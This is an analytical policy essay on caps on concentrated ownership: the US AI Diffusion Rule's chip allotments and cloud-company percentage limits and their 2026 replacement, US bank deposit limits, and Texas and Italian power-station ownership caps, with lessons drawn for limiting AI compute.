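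The rule grouped companies by headquarters and ultimate parent as well as location. An Indian company's data centre in London would not have qualified for the exemption available to a British company's data centre there, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counted as Chinese.

### What a middle-group country could have

The bureau measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Each middle-group country was allotted 790 million TPP for all chips installed from 2025 through 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put this at about 50,000 advanced chips, or 15,800 TPP each, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre has about six times the computing power of one country's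 allotment.

The bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its allotment and refuse them afterwards. Every country had the same allotment, so India, with more than a billion people, had the same limit as Israel. A government could double its allotment by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. Applicants had to attach a firm purchase order, which would have made it harder to use up a country's allotment with applications for chips that nobody intended to buy.

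The bureau planned to count only licensed chips toward a country's allotment, so the allotment did not cap the country's total compute. Any buyer outside the embargoed group could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Thirty such buyers in one country could have imported more in a year than the country's entire three-year allotment.

Larger companies could apply to become "validated end users", which could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they met strict security conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that their chips also did not count toward the country's allotment. The national version of this status was meant mainly for companies from the middle group, and their governments first needed an agreement with Washington.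 Under it, each company got its own allotment in each country where it was approved, starting at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rising to 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

This rising schedule was meant to keep an absolute cap from becoming outdated. The bureau forecast how large a cluster the most advanced models would need and set the allotment about 12 months behind. Its forecast for 2025 looks low. At the end of that year, when an approved company could have had 100,000 H100s in one country, xAI's two main data centres already had more than five times as much computing power. xAI may not have used both sites to train one model, but the allotment was probably still well over a year behind. A three-year schedule is easy for companies to plan around, but it is likely to be wrong by the end.

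### The percentage limits on cloud companies

Companies from the top group could apply for the universal version of the status, which allowed them to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries with one approval. American cloud companies would have been the main users. In return, they had to observe three limits:

- no more than 25 percent of the company's AI compute could be outside the top group of countries
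- no more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside that group
- for an American company, no more than 50 percent could be outside the United States

In its conditions for approved companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined the percentages as shares of the combined TPP of all advanced AI chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. Leased chips counted for the company that owned them. If another company operated the chips, that company needed approval too, but the percentages still applied to the owner's chips.

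An American company that owns one million H100s has to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It can put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, but only 70,000 in any one of them, so it needs at least four such countries to reach 250,000. If it reaches that limit, it can put another 250,000 in allied countries such as Britain or Japan. The table also shows the limits for a much smaller company and for one with about 5 million, roughly what Google owned at the end of 2025.

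| | Owns 100,000 | Owns 1 million | Owns 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the United States | 50,000 | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
| Maximum in all middle-group countries | 25,000 | 250,000 | 1.25 million |
| Maximum in any one middle-group country | 7,000 | 70,000 | 350,000 |

Suppose the company with a million chips already has 70,000 in the UAE and wants 100,000 there. Its total would have to rise to about 1.43 million, because 100,000 is 7 percent of that. To add 30,000 chips in the UAE, it would have to install roughly 400,000 elsewhere. In general, a company needed about 13 chips elsewhere for every chip in a single middle-group country.

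Approved companies had to report their chips facility by facility every February and August, and to give the bureau 60 days' notice before moving any between countries. A company that broke the conditions could lose its status, be refused further chips or face other penalties. These reports would have given the government much of the ownership data needed for a cap on company holdings. Like a chip registry, however, they would not have shown who was renting the chips.

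### Spreading the chips without spreading control

None of the three percentages limited a company's size. A company with every AI chip in the world could have complied by keeping half in the United States, a quarter in allied countries and the rest spread across four middle-group countries. The limits also let larger companies place more chips abroad. A company with 5 million chips could put 350,000 in a single middle-group country, while a start-up with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there, too few for many large customers.

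The national allotments came closer to a hard cap on a company, since they limited how much AI computing power it could have in each country. But American and allied companies could avoid them by obtaining universal status, so the allotments would have applied mostly to potential foreign competitors, which could still grow by winning approval in more countries.

The five largest American owners together had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all five had obtained universal status and used the full 7 percent in one country, they would have had nearly a million chips there. Under an agreement with Washington, that country might also have had 100,000 chips under its doubled allotment and another 100,000 owned by one approved local company. Americans would then have owned about five sixths of the total. This is an extreme case, and more local companies might have won approval,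 but a country could have hosted a great deal of compute while owning little of it.

Hosting a data centre gives a country some power over it, because police can enter the building and the government can cut off the electricity. The 7 percent limit would have kept that power small by capping the share of a company's compute that any one middle-group government could threaten. The Bureau of Industry and Security also addressed this danger by requiring approved companies to have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing their chips.

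The United States would have kept much more power. It could revise the allotments every year, and if either side ended an agreement, it could revoke the approval of that country's companies and the right of American cloud companies to operate there. The United States set these limits alone and applied none to its own holdings, whereas the naval powers negotiated their ratios in 1922. By Philip Pettit's account of domination, the United States would have dominated the middle-group countries however well it treated them.

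The 50 percent limit also worked against 80,000 Hours' suggestion to build data centres in democracies outside the United States. The Diffusion Rule would have kept at least half of every approved American company's compute within reach of the American government, however many allied countries wanted to host it.

### The aims and the objections

The bureau wanted to stop China and other embargoed countries from obtaining advanced AI, partly because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips. It also wanted to preserve the United States' lead rather than spread power, and the White House spoke of ensuring that the world's AI ran on "American rails". Privacy Security Academy's *Whats Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) adds that the rule was partly a response to growing demand for chips from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had their own foreign-policy ambitions.

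*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the best argument for limiting where companies can put AI compute. Cloud companies choose sites where electricity is cheap, construction is easy and governments offer subsidies. Some of those places are exposed to Chinese influence, and companies have little reason to consider that risk. Without a limit, many separate business decisions could move much of the world's AI compute to countries that the United States would not have chosen.

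Critics replied that the limits would restrict compute everywhere. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* described the effect as government-mandated "global compute scarcity" and called the criteria for universal status unclear. The scarcity argument depends on how easily companies can build data centres in the United States or allied countries. If a company can't get enough electricity there, the 13-to-1 ratio also stops it from growing in the Gulf, and some chips never get built. If it can, the limits change where the data centres go and raise their cost, but don't necessarily reduce total compute much.

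Nvidia and Microsoft publicly opposed the rule, arguing that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. This risk was small in the short run, because Chinese companies owned so little of the world's AI compute that they probably had few chips to spare. It is more serious over a decade, because a country that builds its data centres around Chinese chips and software may not switch back. The European Commission objected that the rule treated its member states unequally. A company could have bought chips freely for a data centre in Germany but not for one in Poland.

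### Withdrawal and the rules that followed

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), the administration claimed that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. A cap on company holdings could avoid the diplomatic objection because it would not need to rank countries, but the objection about innovation would apply to almost any limit on compute.

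The bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule but did not delete it. In late August 2026, the percentage limits still appeared in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. Meanwhile, policy had shifted toward selling more American AI abroad. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), an order that aimed to have American AI adopted worldwide. By August 2026, the bureau also had a list of approved recipients in the UAE that could receive certain advanced chips without a licence.

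Concern about evasion then led to tighter controls. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that a Chinese-owned company needed a licence wherever its subsidiary was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an enforcement gap may have let such companies buy advanced Nvidia chips without licences for 18 months, although administration officials disputed that the gap existed. In November the bureau issued a broader rule on remote access. Dille's *Commerce Department Moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes this rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

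The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it removed the worldwide licence requirement, the controls on model weights and the validated status for data centres, and with them the allotments and the three percentage limits. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence in these main cases:

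- The buyer is in one of about 45 listed countries. Some 40 were already on the list, and the bureau added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion.
- The buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever the chips are going.
- The chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from those embargoed places access to more than 12 million TPP.

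The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s. The figure triggers a review rather than setting a hard cap, because the bureau will consider each application individually. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the new requirement for the five added countries if the exporter reports the sale, so the successor rule also gives American owners an advantage abroad.

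The data-centre control comes closer to limiting the use of compute than the Diffusion Rule's percentages do. It covers access through intermediaries and combines data centres that share computing work, so a customer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its rentals among linked sites. It can also apply to chips already installed if a foreign data centre later starts serving a restricted customer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). To comply, operators have to find out who owns their customers and how much compute each customer uses. A regulator enforcing a cap on rented compute would need the same information.

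It is unclear whether the bureau has the legal power to demand this. It had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports both facts and describes signs of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. If courts decide that export law doesn't cover rented compute, Congress would have to pass a new law before the government could control it. A cap on what American companies own or use at home would probably need a new law however the courts rule, since the bureau's authority covers exports and transfers abroad.

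## The 10 percent limits on American banks

Two American laws set a 10 percent limit on how large a bank may become by buying others. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 applies the limit to deposits, and Section 622 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies it to a broader measure of what financial companies owe. Neither law is a hard cap on market share, because a bank may pass 10 percent by attracting more customers. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, passed 10 percent this way, and in 2023 regulators still let it buy a failing competitor.

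### What the two laws count

The table compares the deposit rule with section 622. The deposit rule's wording appears in *Market Share Cap*, a page from ILSR, a nonprofit that opposes concentrated economic power. Section 622 is in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*.

| | Riegle-Neal Act | Dodd-Frank Act, section 622 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Deposits the buyer would control after the deal, including those of affiliated banks | The buyer's total liabilities after the deal, including those of its subsidiaries |
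| Denominator | All deposits at insured institutions in the United States | Liabilities of all the financial companies under the law |
| Deals covered | Purchases of insured institutions in another state | Purchases of any kind of company |
| Exceptions | Failing institutions | Failing banks, deals that the government's deposit insurer assists, and very small increases |

For most American companies, section 622 calculates liabilities as risk-weighted assets minus capital. Risk-weighted assets count safe assets at less than their full value, and capital is the money, mostly shareholders', that absorbs losses. Suppose a bank has $400 billion of government bonds weighted at 0 percent, $200 billion of mortgages weighted at 50 percent, and $400 billion of business loans weighted at 100 percent. Its risk-weighted assets are $500 billion. If it has $60 billion of capital, its liabilities under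 section 622 are $440 billion, although it owes $940 billion in the ordinary accounting sense. It could borrow to buy more government bonds without moving any closer to the limit.

Before the limit took effect, Congress asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators, to study it. The Council's *Study & Recommendations Regarding Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2011) found that nobody could calculate the denominator as the law defined it, because some of the companies had never had to work out their risk-weighted assets. The Council recommended using those companies' ordinary liabilities instead, mostly as a temporary measure, and admitted that this might inflate the denominator and let a large bank make a purchase that the law should have blocked. Its preliminary estimate of the denominator for the end of 2009 was $14.3 trillion, which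 would have put the limit at $1.43 trillion, and only four banks had even half that much.

Year-end figures also arrive months late and can jump when a large company enters or leaves the total. The Council therefore recommended using the average of the previous two years, which the Federal Reserve would publish by July. An average works well enough for banking, but it would distort shares of compute because compute grows so quickly. At the recent rate of about 3.3 times a year, a world total of 100 units becomes 330 a year later, and the average is 215. A company with 33 units would have 10 percent of the latest total but 15 percent of the average.

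The Council noticed another problem with the attribution rule. Section 622 counts an American company's liabilities worldwide but only the American liabilities of a foreign one, so a large foreign bank with a small American business might be able to buy an American bank that no large American competitor could. A cap on compute that counted foreign companies' chips only inside the United States would give those companies the same advantage.

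### Growing past 10 percent

No bank was near the deposit limit when Congress passed it in 1994. Acquisitions then brought three banks up to it, according to the Council's figures for shares of national deposits.

| Percent of national deposits | 2003 | 2004 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 7.41 | 9.99 | 10.01 | 10.61 | 11.99 |
| Wells Fargo | 4.55 | 4.61 | 4.15 | 9.90 | 9.94 |
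| JPMorgan Chase | 3.76 | 6.83 | 7.43 | 9.99 | 8.49 |
| Citigroup | 3.55 | 3.45 | 4.24 | 4.36 | 4.26 |

Two banks ended a year at 9.99 percent and a third at 9.90, which suggests but doesn't prove that they planned around the limit. Bank of America went over by buying institutions that the 1994 law did not cover, because the limit did not then apply to purchases of thrifts, which are savings institutions that mostly make home loans. Dodd-Frank closed that gap.

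A bank near the deposit limit that wanted to buy a competitor could also get further under the limit by replacing some deposits with the same amount of borrowing from the financial markets. It would be just as large, but its funding would be less stable, because market lenders tend to withdraw their money faster than depositors. The Council described this as an incentive and did not measure how often banks acted on it. The incentive was one reason to welcome section 622, which also counts other liabilities.

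Neither law limits how much a bank can grow without acquiring others. The Council did not think this mattered much in 2011, because large banks had rarely gained much deposit share that way. If that continued, it expected the two limits to keep a bank's share from rising far above 10 percent.

Fortune (2023) put JPMorgan's share of national deposits at just over 10 percent in 2014 and 16.1 percent at the end of 2022. The bank's deposits had grown 62 percent since 2019, to $2.2 trillion, as pandemic aid from the government added to customers' accounts and much of the money went to the banks that looked safest. Fortune's figures imply a national total of about $13.7 trillion. A wider definition of deposits would raise that total and reduce JPMorgan's share, so the bank may have held less than 16.1 percent under the Riegle-Neal formula.

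This gap would matter more for compute than for deposits. A limit on buying other companies would hardly have slowed Google, whose data centres mostly use chips it designed itself.

### The sale of First Republic

The San Francisco bank First Republic had $229.1 billion in assets and $103.9 billion in deposits in mid-April 2023, according to the bank-compliance service Compliance Alliance. By the end of the month it was close to collapse, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and disposes of failed banks, was collecting bids for it. JPMorgan was already over the deposit limit, so it could buy First Republic only under an exception. The Star's *If JPMorgan wins First Republic, OCC standing by for key nod* (2023) reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of JPMorgan's main regulators, was ready to rule quickly on a deal that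 weekend.

California's regulator closed First Republic early on 1 May and handed it to the FDIC, which sold it to JPMorgan the same day. The exception applied because the OCC had determined that First Republic was in default, according to Better Markets (2024), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. JPMorgan took on $92 billion of deposits and acquired $173 billion of loans and $30 billion of securities, the ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported, and the FDIC agreed to share losses on First Republic's home and commercial loans. First Republic's deposits were already part of the national total, so the sale increased JPMorgan's deposits but not the total. By Fortune's figures, JPMorgan's share rose from 16.1 to about 16.8 percent.

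The exception for failing banks, which *The 1994 regulatory loophole that led to Jamie Dimon’s First Republic coup* (Zillman, 2023) called a loophole, has a clear purpose, because the deposit insurance fund pays less if a strong buyer takes over a failed bank. JPMorgan Chase (2023) said competitive bidding had kept the fund's costs to a minimum. Excluding the largest bank from the auction might have meant accepting a worse offer.

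Critics answered that a low price today can make a later failure more expensive. Americans for Financial Reform (2023), a coalition that also favours stricter regulation, compared the bids using the score by which regulators estimate how much damage a large bank's collapse would do. It wrote that JPMorgan's bid added between 800 and 1,400 percent more risk to the banking system than other reported bids, including those from two smaller banks, PNC and Citizens. The coalition opposed the deal, but its comparison includes a cost that the auction price leaves out.

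JPMorgan had also bought Washington Mutual when it failed in 2008. In *When a Cap is not a Cap*, the bank-rating firm BauerFinancial notes that the two banks' failures were the largest in American history. An exception for failing banks tends to favour the largest company, because it is often best able to take over a big failed bank at short notice. Section 622 sets no deadline for getting back under the limit, so once the Federal Reserve consents to an exception, the buyer can stay above the limit indefinitely.

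### The Brown-Kaufman amendment

In 2010 two Democratic senators, Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman, tried to add what Brown called "a hard limit" to the Dodd-Frank bill, according to the Congressional Record. Their amendment was based on their *Safe, Accountable, Fair, and Efficient Banking Act of 2010*, which would have barred any bank holding company (a company that owns banks) from having more than 10 percent of national deposits, no matter how it had gained them. The Federal Reserve would have had to make any company over the limit sell or transfer assets.

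The bill also limited other liabilities to 2 percent of American gross domestic product (GDP) for a bank holding company and 3 percent for a large financial company without a bank. Brown told the Senate that the six largest banks had assets of $9 trillion, or 63 percent of GDP, which implies that 2 percent was about $290 billion. Tying the limit to GDP made it much stricter than a limit on share of the industry, because banks that all grew together would still move closer to it unless the economy grew as fast.

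Banks would also have needed capital worth at least 6 percent of their assets, or no more than about $17 of assets for every dollar of capital. Regulators could have suspended this rule in an emergency if they published their reasons and a plan for bringing the bank back into compliance. The size limits had no emergency exemption.

The debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Text of Amendments* (2010) lasted about five minutes per side. Brown said that the six banks' assets had been only 17 percent of GDP fifteen years earlier, and that they could borrow at 0.8 percentage points less than smaller banks, which would help them grow further. Kaufman argued that Congress should set the limits itself rather than leave them to regulators. Americans for Financial Reform's *Summary of the SAFE Banking Act (a.k.a. Brown-Kaufman amendment)* (2010) made the same point more bluntly, pointing out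 that these regulators had failed before the crisis.

Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Banking Committee, replied that the crisis had hit firms that took too much risk, which were not always the largest. He called the cap arbitrary and noted that only four of the world's fifty largest banks were American. He said the bill already let regulators break up a bank that endangered the system and contained a 10 percent limit on liabilities. That limit, in section 622, would not have made any bank smaller. Judd Gregg, a Republican, asked why Congress should break up healthy companies, and whether McDonald's, Walmart, Microsoft or Google would be next.

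Kaufman reasonably answered the objection about competitiveness by pointing out that Citigroup would have shrunk only to its size in 2002, when it competed internationally without difficulty. Research that the Council reviewed a year later partly supports him. Most studies using data from before 2000 found that growth stopped making banks more efficient somewhere between $100 million and $25 billion in assets, far below the size of the largest banks. Some newer studies found gains even for the largest banks, though often modest ones. The Council warned that estimates drawn mainly from smaller banks may not apply to the largest.

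Gregg's question also applies to AI. Brown and Kaufman could distinguish a bank from McDonald's because a large bank's failure can bring down the rest of the economy. Someone who proposes a compute cap to prevent a power seizure needs a different answer, because the danger would come from a successful company. They have to argue that control of enough compute gives a company power over people who never chose to deal with it, which is harder to demonstrate than the harm from a bank collapse.

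The Senate rejected the amendment by 61 votes to 33. Just before that, it voted 59 to 35 against extending the limits to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that finance mortgages. Christopher Dodd, who managed the bill, said that 97 percent of American mortgages went through the two companies and that a limit without a replacement would cause an immediate economic shock. The companies' dominance of the mortgage market made them dangerous, but it was also the argument against capping them. Legislators who wait until one company provides most of a country's AI compute may face the same argument.

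### Charging banks for their size

Regulators can also discourage size without forbidding it. Dodd-Frank requires the Federal Reserve to set special standards for large bank holding companies, including capital requirements. The Federal Reserve scores the most important banks by how much damage their failure could do and adds a capital surcharge that rises with the score. A bank with a higher score must get more of its funding from shareholders, who usually expect a higher return than lenders do.

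Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, its shareholders expect 10 percent a year and its lenders accept 4 percent. Each percentage point of surcharge makes it replace $10 billion of debt with shareholders' money, at a cost of $600 million a year. The bank will still grow if it expects growth to earn more than that. If the surcharge rises in steps, a bank just below a step has good reason to stay there, because the higher rate applies to all its risk-weighted assets, not only the new ones. But it may stay below the step by moving business into forms that count less toward its score, much as a bank near the deposit limit could replace deposits with other borrowing.

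JPMorgan kept growing under this system. Better Markets put its assets at nearly $4 trillion at the end of 2023. The surcharge may have slowed that growth, but it clearly did not cap it.

A capital surcharge can be worthwhile even if the bank never shrinks, because the extra capital absorbs losses and makes failure less likely. Jensen likens some compute owners to such banks, but extra capital would not stop one of them from using its chips to gain political power. A charge on compute would reduce that danger only if it were high enough to make the company buy fewer chips, and the richest companies could most easily afford it.

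## Ownership limits on power stations in Texas and Italy

In 1999 the Texas Legislature passed a law that opened the state's electricity business to competition. A region's grid could qualify for competition only if nobody owned and controlled more than 20 percent of the generating capacity that served it. Unlike the American bank laws, which restrict only growth through takeovers, the Texas limit applies to a company's total share, so an electricity generator can break it by building power stations as well as by buying a competitor. Most of the available evidence on how the limit works comes from ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, a name for both a grid region and the organisation that runs it.

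### How Texas counts power stations

The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates the industry, adopted a counting rule in 2000. A company's share is the capacity it owns and controls in the region, or could deliver there, divided by all the capacity in the region or able to deliver to it. The Texas Administrative Code's *Share of Installed Generation Capacity* adds these instructions:

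- A company's total includes its affiliates' plants, and plants that will start operating within 12 months.
- A plant on the border between two regions counts in each according to where it sold its electricity the year before.
- Plants that companies run for their own use count, but plants of one megawatt (MW) or less do not.
- If a company owns plants in a neighbouring region, its total also includes the summer capacity of the transmission links available to import their electricity.

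The 12-month rule is similar to counting chips on order toward a compute cap. It covers only the next year, so it excludes speculative projects but also plants that a company has firmly committed to build later.

Wind and solar farms count for less than their full capacity because they often produce little when demand is highest. *Estimate of Installed Generation Capacity in ERCOT* (Roth, 2025), a memo from the commission's staff, gives the share of their capacity that counts. The staff update these shares using output at the latest summer peak.

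| 1,000 MW of | Counted in 2024 | Counted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 760 MW | 710 MW |
| Wind on the coast | 600 MW | 550 MW |
| Wind in the Panhandle (the far north) | 290 MW | 280 MW |
| Wind elsewhere | 220 MW | 210 MW |

Suppose a company has 15,000 MW of gas plants, 4,000 MW of solar, 2,000 MW of wind in west Texas, and a 1,000 MW gas plant that will open in eight months. The nominal total is 22,000 MW, but the commission would count 19,260 MW. Roth put the regional total at 136,423 MW in March 2025, so the company's share would be 14.1 percent.

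That total had been 118,651 MW in January 2024, so the most that one company could own rose from about 23,700 MW to 27,300 MW in 14 months without any change to the law. The total also includes mothballed plants, which their owners have shut but could reopen, and Roth warns against using it to judge whether Texas has enough electricity. A plant that needs months of work before it can run reduces every other owner's calculated share, even though it can't supply customers on a hot afternoon.

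Texas uses a different total capacity figure for a separate exemption from its wholesale market-power rules, which has a 5 percent threshold. This total excludes imports and renewable plants whose output nobody can control, and it was 98,702 MW in 2025. A company with 20,000 MW of gas plants would have 14.7 percent of the larger total but 20.3 percent of the smaller one. The smaller total is probably the better guide to the company's market power after sunset, when solar farms produce nothing.

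The legislature also made an exception for the largest incumbents, the companies it had most reason to restrain. A company affiliated with a utility that had more than 27 percent of a region's capacity at the start of 1999 could exclude certain old plants in areas with poor air quality from its own total if it had promised to comply with another part of the law. An application for a state environmental permit was normally enough proof of this promise. The plants still counted in the regional total, so the company's share fell without it selling anything. At most three utilities in a region could have had more than 27 percent of its capacity.

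### What a company above the limit has to do

Everyone who owns generating plants and sells electricity in Texas must report their capacity, their sales, and how much capacity is for their own use or under contract to others. The commission uses these reports to monitor each owner's share. It also chooses an independent market monitor, which has full access to the grid operator's control centre and records but cannot punish anyone. Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report* (2025), the monitor's annual review, examines the structure of the market separately from the conduct of suppliers.

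If the commission finds that a company is above the 20 percent limit, it must order the company to file a plan within 60 days to get back under it. The company may propose to sell plants, swap them for plants in another region, auction the right to use some of its capacity, or sell that right for at least four years. It may also propose "any reasonable method of mitigation". The commission has 180 days to approve, change or reject the plan, but it may not change the plan to require divestiture. If the commission does not approve a plan in time, it can make the company auction the right to use all its capacity above the limit.

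The buyer of such a right decides when the capacity runs, subject to outages and the grid operator's instructions, while the seller keeps the plant. Before competition began, every utility with at least 400 MW also had to auction the use of 15 percent of its Texas capacity. Because auctioned capacity did not count toward its share, a utility that owned 23.5 percent of the region's plants could get down to 20 percent through the compulsory auction alone. The utility's affiliates could not buy from it at the auction, which prevented the most obvious way of keeping control.

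This remedy suits compute well because a regulator could require a company to rent out its excess chips rather than sell them. A minimum term of four years would make it harder for the owner to take the chips back when a competitor became a threat, although four years is a large part of a chip's useful life. The Texas timetable would be less suitable because filing a plan and deciding on it can take about eight months. In that time, a company at the 20 percent limit would reach nearly 25 percent if its compute tripled each year while everyone else's doubled.

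The law's wording may leave a larger gap. It counts plants that a company both owns and controls, so on a literal reading a company could own 15 percent of the region's capacity, direct another 15 percent under contracts with other owners, and still be below the limit. A 2007 bill in the Texas Legislature would have counted capacity that a company owned or controlled, in any combination. Another bill that year would have made the same kind of change and applied the 20 percent test to smaller zones of the grid.

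Two later bills in the Texas Legislature, one in 2021 and *TX HB3054* in 2023, would have raised the limit to 25 percent, but neither changed it. A 2026 copy of the Texas Utilities Code's *Limitation of Ownership of Installed Capacity* (1999) still has the original wording and lists no amendments. This suggests that a cap can survive politically, though a limit may face less opposition if it rarely forces anyone to sell.

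### The merger of Vistra and Dynegy

The limit applies most directly to mergers. Under the current law, two generators must ask the commission for approval to merge if together they would have more than 10 percent of a region's capacity. The commission must approve the deal unless it would break the 20 percent limit, in which case it can demand changes first. If the commission doesn't decide within 120 days, the deal goes through.

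In October 2017 the Texas generator Vistra Energy agreed to buy its competitor Dynegy for $1.7 billion. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, the combined company would own 18,807 MW in ERCOT, and the commission's staff said it would have to sell 1,281 MW. If the staff used the same figure and wanted to bring the company down to exactly the 20 percent limit, they put its initial share at about 21.5 percent. Vistra's chief executive, Curt Morgan, had expected to exceed the limit by only about 900 MW. He called the limit "pretty much a bright line test", but told analysts that there was a way to comply without selling anything and declined to explain it.

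How the limit applied then depended on how the commission counted the cables between ERCOT and neighbouring grids. TCAP, which publishes a newsletter on Texas electricity, reported that commissioner Arthur D'Andrea wrote just before a meeting on the merger that he would leave import capacity over these cables out of Vistra's share. There is a reasonable case for either method, because a company with plants on both sides of a cable could fill it with its own electricity, but its competitors may want to use it too.

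The commission approved the deal with conditions that let the company avoid selling plants, according to RTO Insider's *Texas PUC Conditionally Approves Vistra-Dynegy Merger*. Vistra Energy (2018) told investors that the merger closed on 9 April, ahead of schedule and without any required sale of its gas plants in ERCOT. The cap may still have had an effect, since Vistra had planned around it from the start and might otherwise have tried to buy more. But the dispute was over 1.5 percentage points of market share, and a choice about cables could change the calculated share by about that much. By March 2025 the region's total capacity had grown so much that the same 18,807 MW would have been less than 14 percent of it.

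### Italy's 50 percent limit

Italy set a looser limit than Texas, but it led to a much larger sale. From 1 January 2003, the Italian government's *D.Lgs. 16 3 1999 n. 79* (1999), usually called the Bersani decree, barred any company from producing or importing more than half of the total electricity produced in and imported into Italy. The competition authority was responsible for checking compliance. The limit most affected Enel, which the state privatised during the same reforms (Giachetti Fantini, 2017, *La liberalizzazione del mercato dell’energia elettrica e del gas naturale*).

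The Italian government approved Enel's plan to give up about 15,000 MW of plants, nearly twelve times what the Texas staff wanted from Vistra. Enel put the plants into three new companies to sell the shares, according to the energy regulator ARERA. The government told Enel how to carry out the sales and to finish them much earlier than planned.

Selling whole companies has an advantage over selling plants one at a time, because each buyer gets a working business large enough to compete. If the three companies had been equal in size, each would have had about 5,000 MW. But the method's success depends on who buys, since one buyer for all three would have created a single large competitor. Italy's government was also dealing with a company it was privatising, whereas a regulator that ordered Google to put a million chips into new companies would face private owners who could fight the order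 in court.

Italy limited how much electricity a company supplied over time, while Texas limits how much a company's plants could supply. Measuring output avoids disputes over how to count mothballed plants and wind farms, but it also lets a company over the limit comply by running its plants less. Suppose a country uses 300 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year and one company produces 160 of them, or 53 percent. The company can get down to 50 percent by selling plants or by producing 10 terawatt-hours less. If it cuts production when demand is high and few other plants are available, it also raises the price of electricity.

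An output limit also gives little weight to plants that run only when demand is high. In the same country, 5,000 MW of plants that run for 200 hours a year produce one terawatt-hour, a third of 1 percent of the total, but the country may need them to prevent blackouts in those hours. A yearly limit on compute use would have a similar weakness. A company that used all the world's AI chips for six months and none for the next six would have a 50 percent share for the year.

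### Why a company below the limit can still raise prices

Electricity is hard to store in large amounts, so supply has to match demand from moment to moment. A generating company's power over prices depends on whether customers can do without its output at that moment, which its share of capacity doesn't show. Suppose a region has 100 gigawatts (GW) of working plants and demand of 85 GW, and one company owns 20 GW, exactly the Texas limit. Its competitors can supply at most 80 GW, so the other 5 GW has to come from the company. This makes it a pivotal supplier, and it can ask almost any price for those 5 GW unless customers cut their use or a regulator steps in.

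Under the pivotal-supplier test, a company is pivotal if the other companies' combined capacity is too small to meet demand. If K is total capacity, D is demand and k is the company's own capacity, this means K − k < D. Equivalently, the company's capacity exceeds the system's spare capacity, or k > K − D. In the example, spare capacity is 15 GW, so any company with more than 15 GW is pivotal, including many that comply easily with a 20 percent cap.

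The company loses sales when it holds back electricity, so even when it is pivotal, holding back is profitable only if the price rises enough. Suppose its plants cost $30 per megawatt-hour to run, the competitive price is $40, and it would sell all 20 GW at that price. It would make $10 per megawatt-hour, or $200,000 an hour. If it holds out for a higher price when demand is 85 GW, it sells only the 5 GW that nobody else can supply. It must then make $40 per megawatt-hour to earn the same $200,000, so holding out is more profitable once the price is above $70. The table gives the same calculation at other levels of demand.

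| Demand | A company is pivotal if it has more than | Needed from the 20 GW company | Holding out pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 GW | 40 GW | nothing | not pivotal |
| 80 GW | 20 GW | nothing | not pivotal |
| 85 GW | 15 GW | 5 GW | $70 |
| 90 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW | $50 |
| 95 GW | 5 GW | 15 GW | about $43 |

The company's share is 20 percent in every row. It is not pivotal on a mild day, but on a very hot day it profits from even a small price rise. At 95 GW of demand, a company with 6 percent of capacity is pivotal too. A company with half the capacity would be pivotal whenever demand was above 50 GW, so a limit as high as Italy's could leave one company indispensable for most of the year.

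Long-term contracts can remove the motive to withhold electricity. If the 20 GW company has sold 10 GW at a fixed price of $40 but produces only 5 GW, it has to buy the other 5 GW at the price it has just pushed up, so it loses money. The test also misses some companies that have power over prices. A company that is not pivotal may still gain by shutting a cheap plant, if that brings a more expensive plant into use and raises the price for everything the company still sells. Two companies with 20 GW each are jointly pivotal whenever demand exceeds 60 GW, although neither is pivotal alone until demand passes 80 GW.

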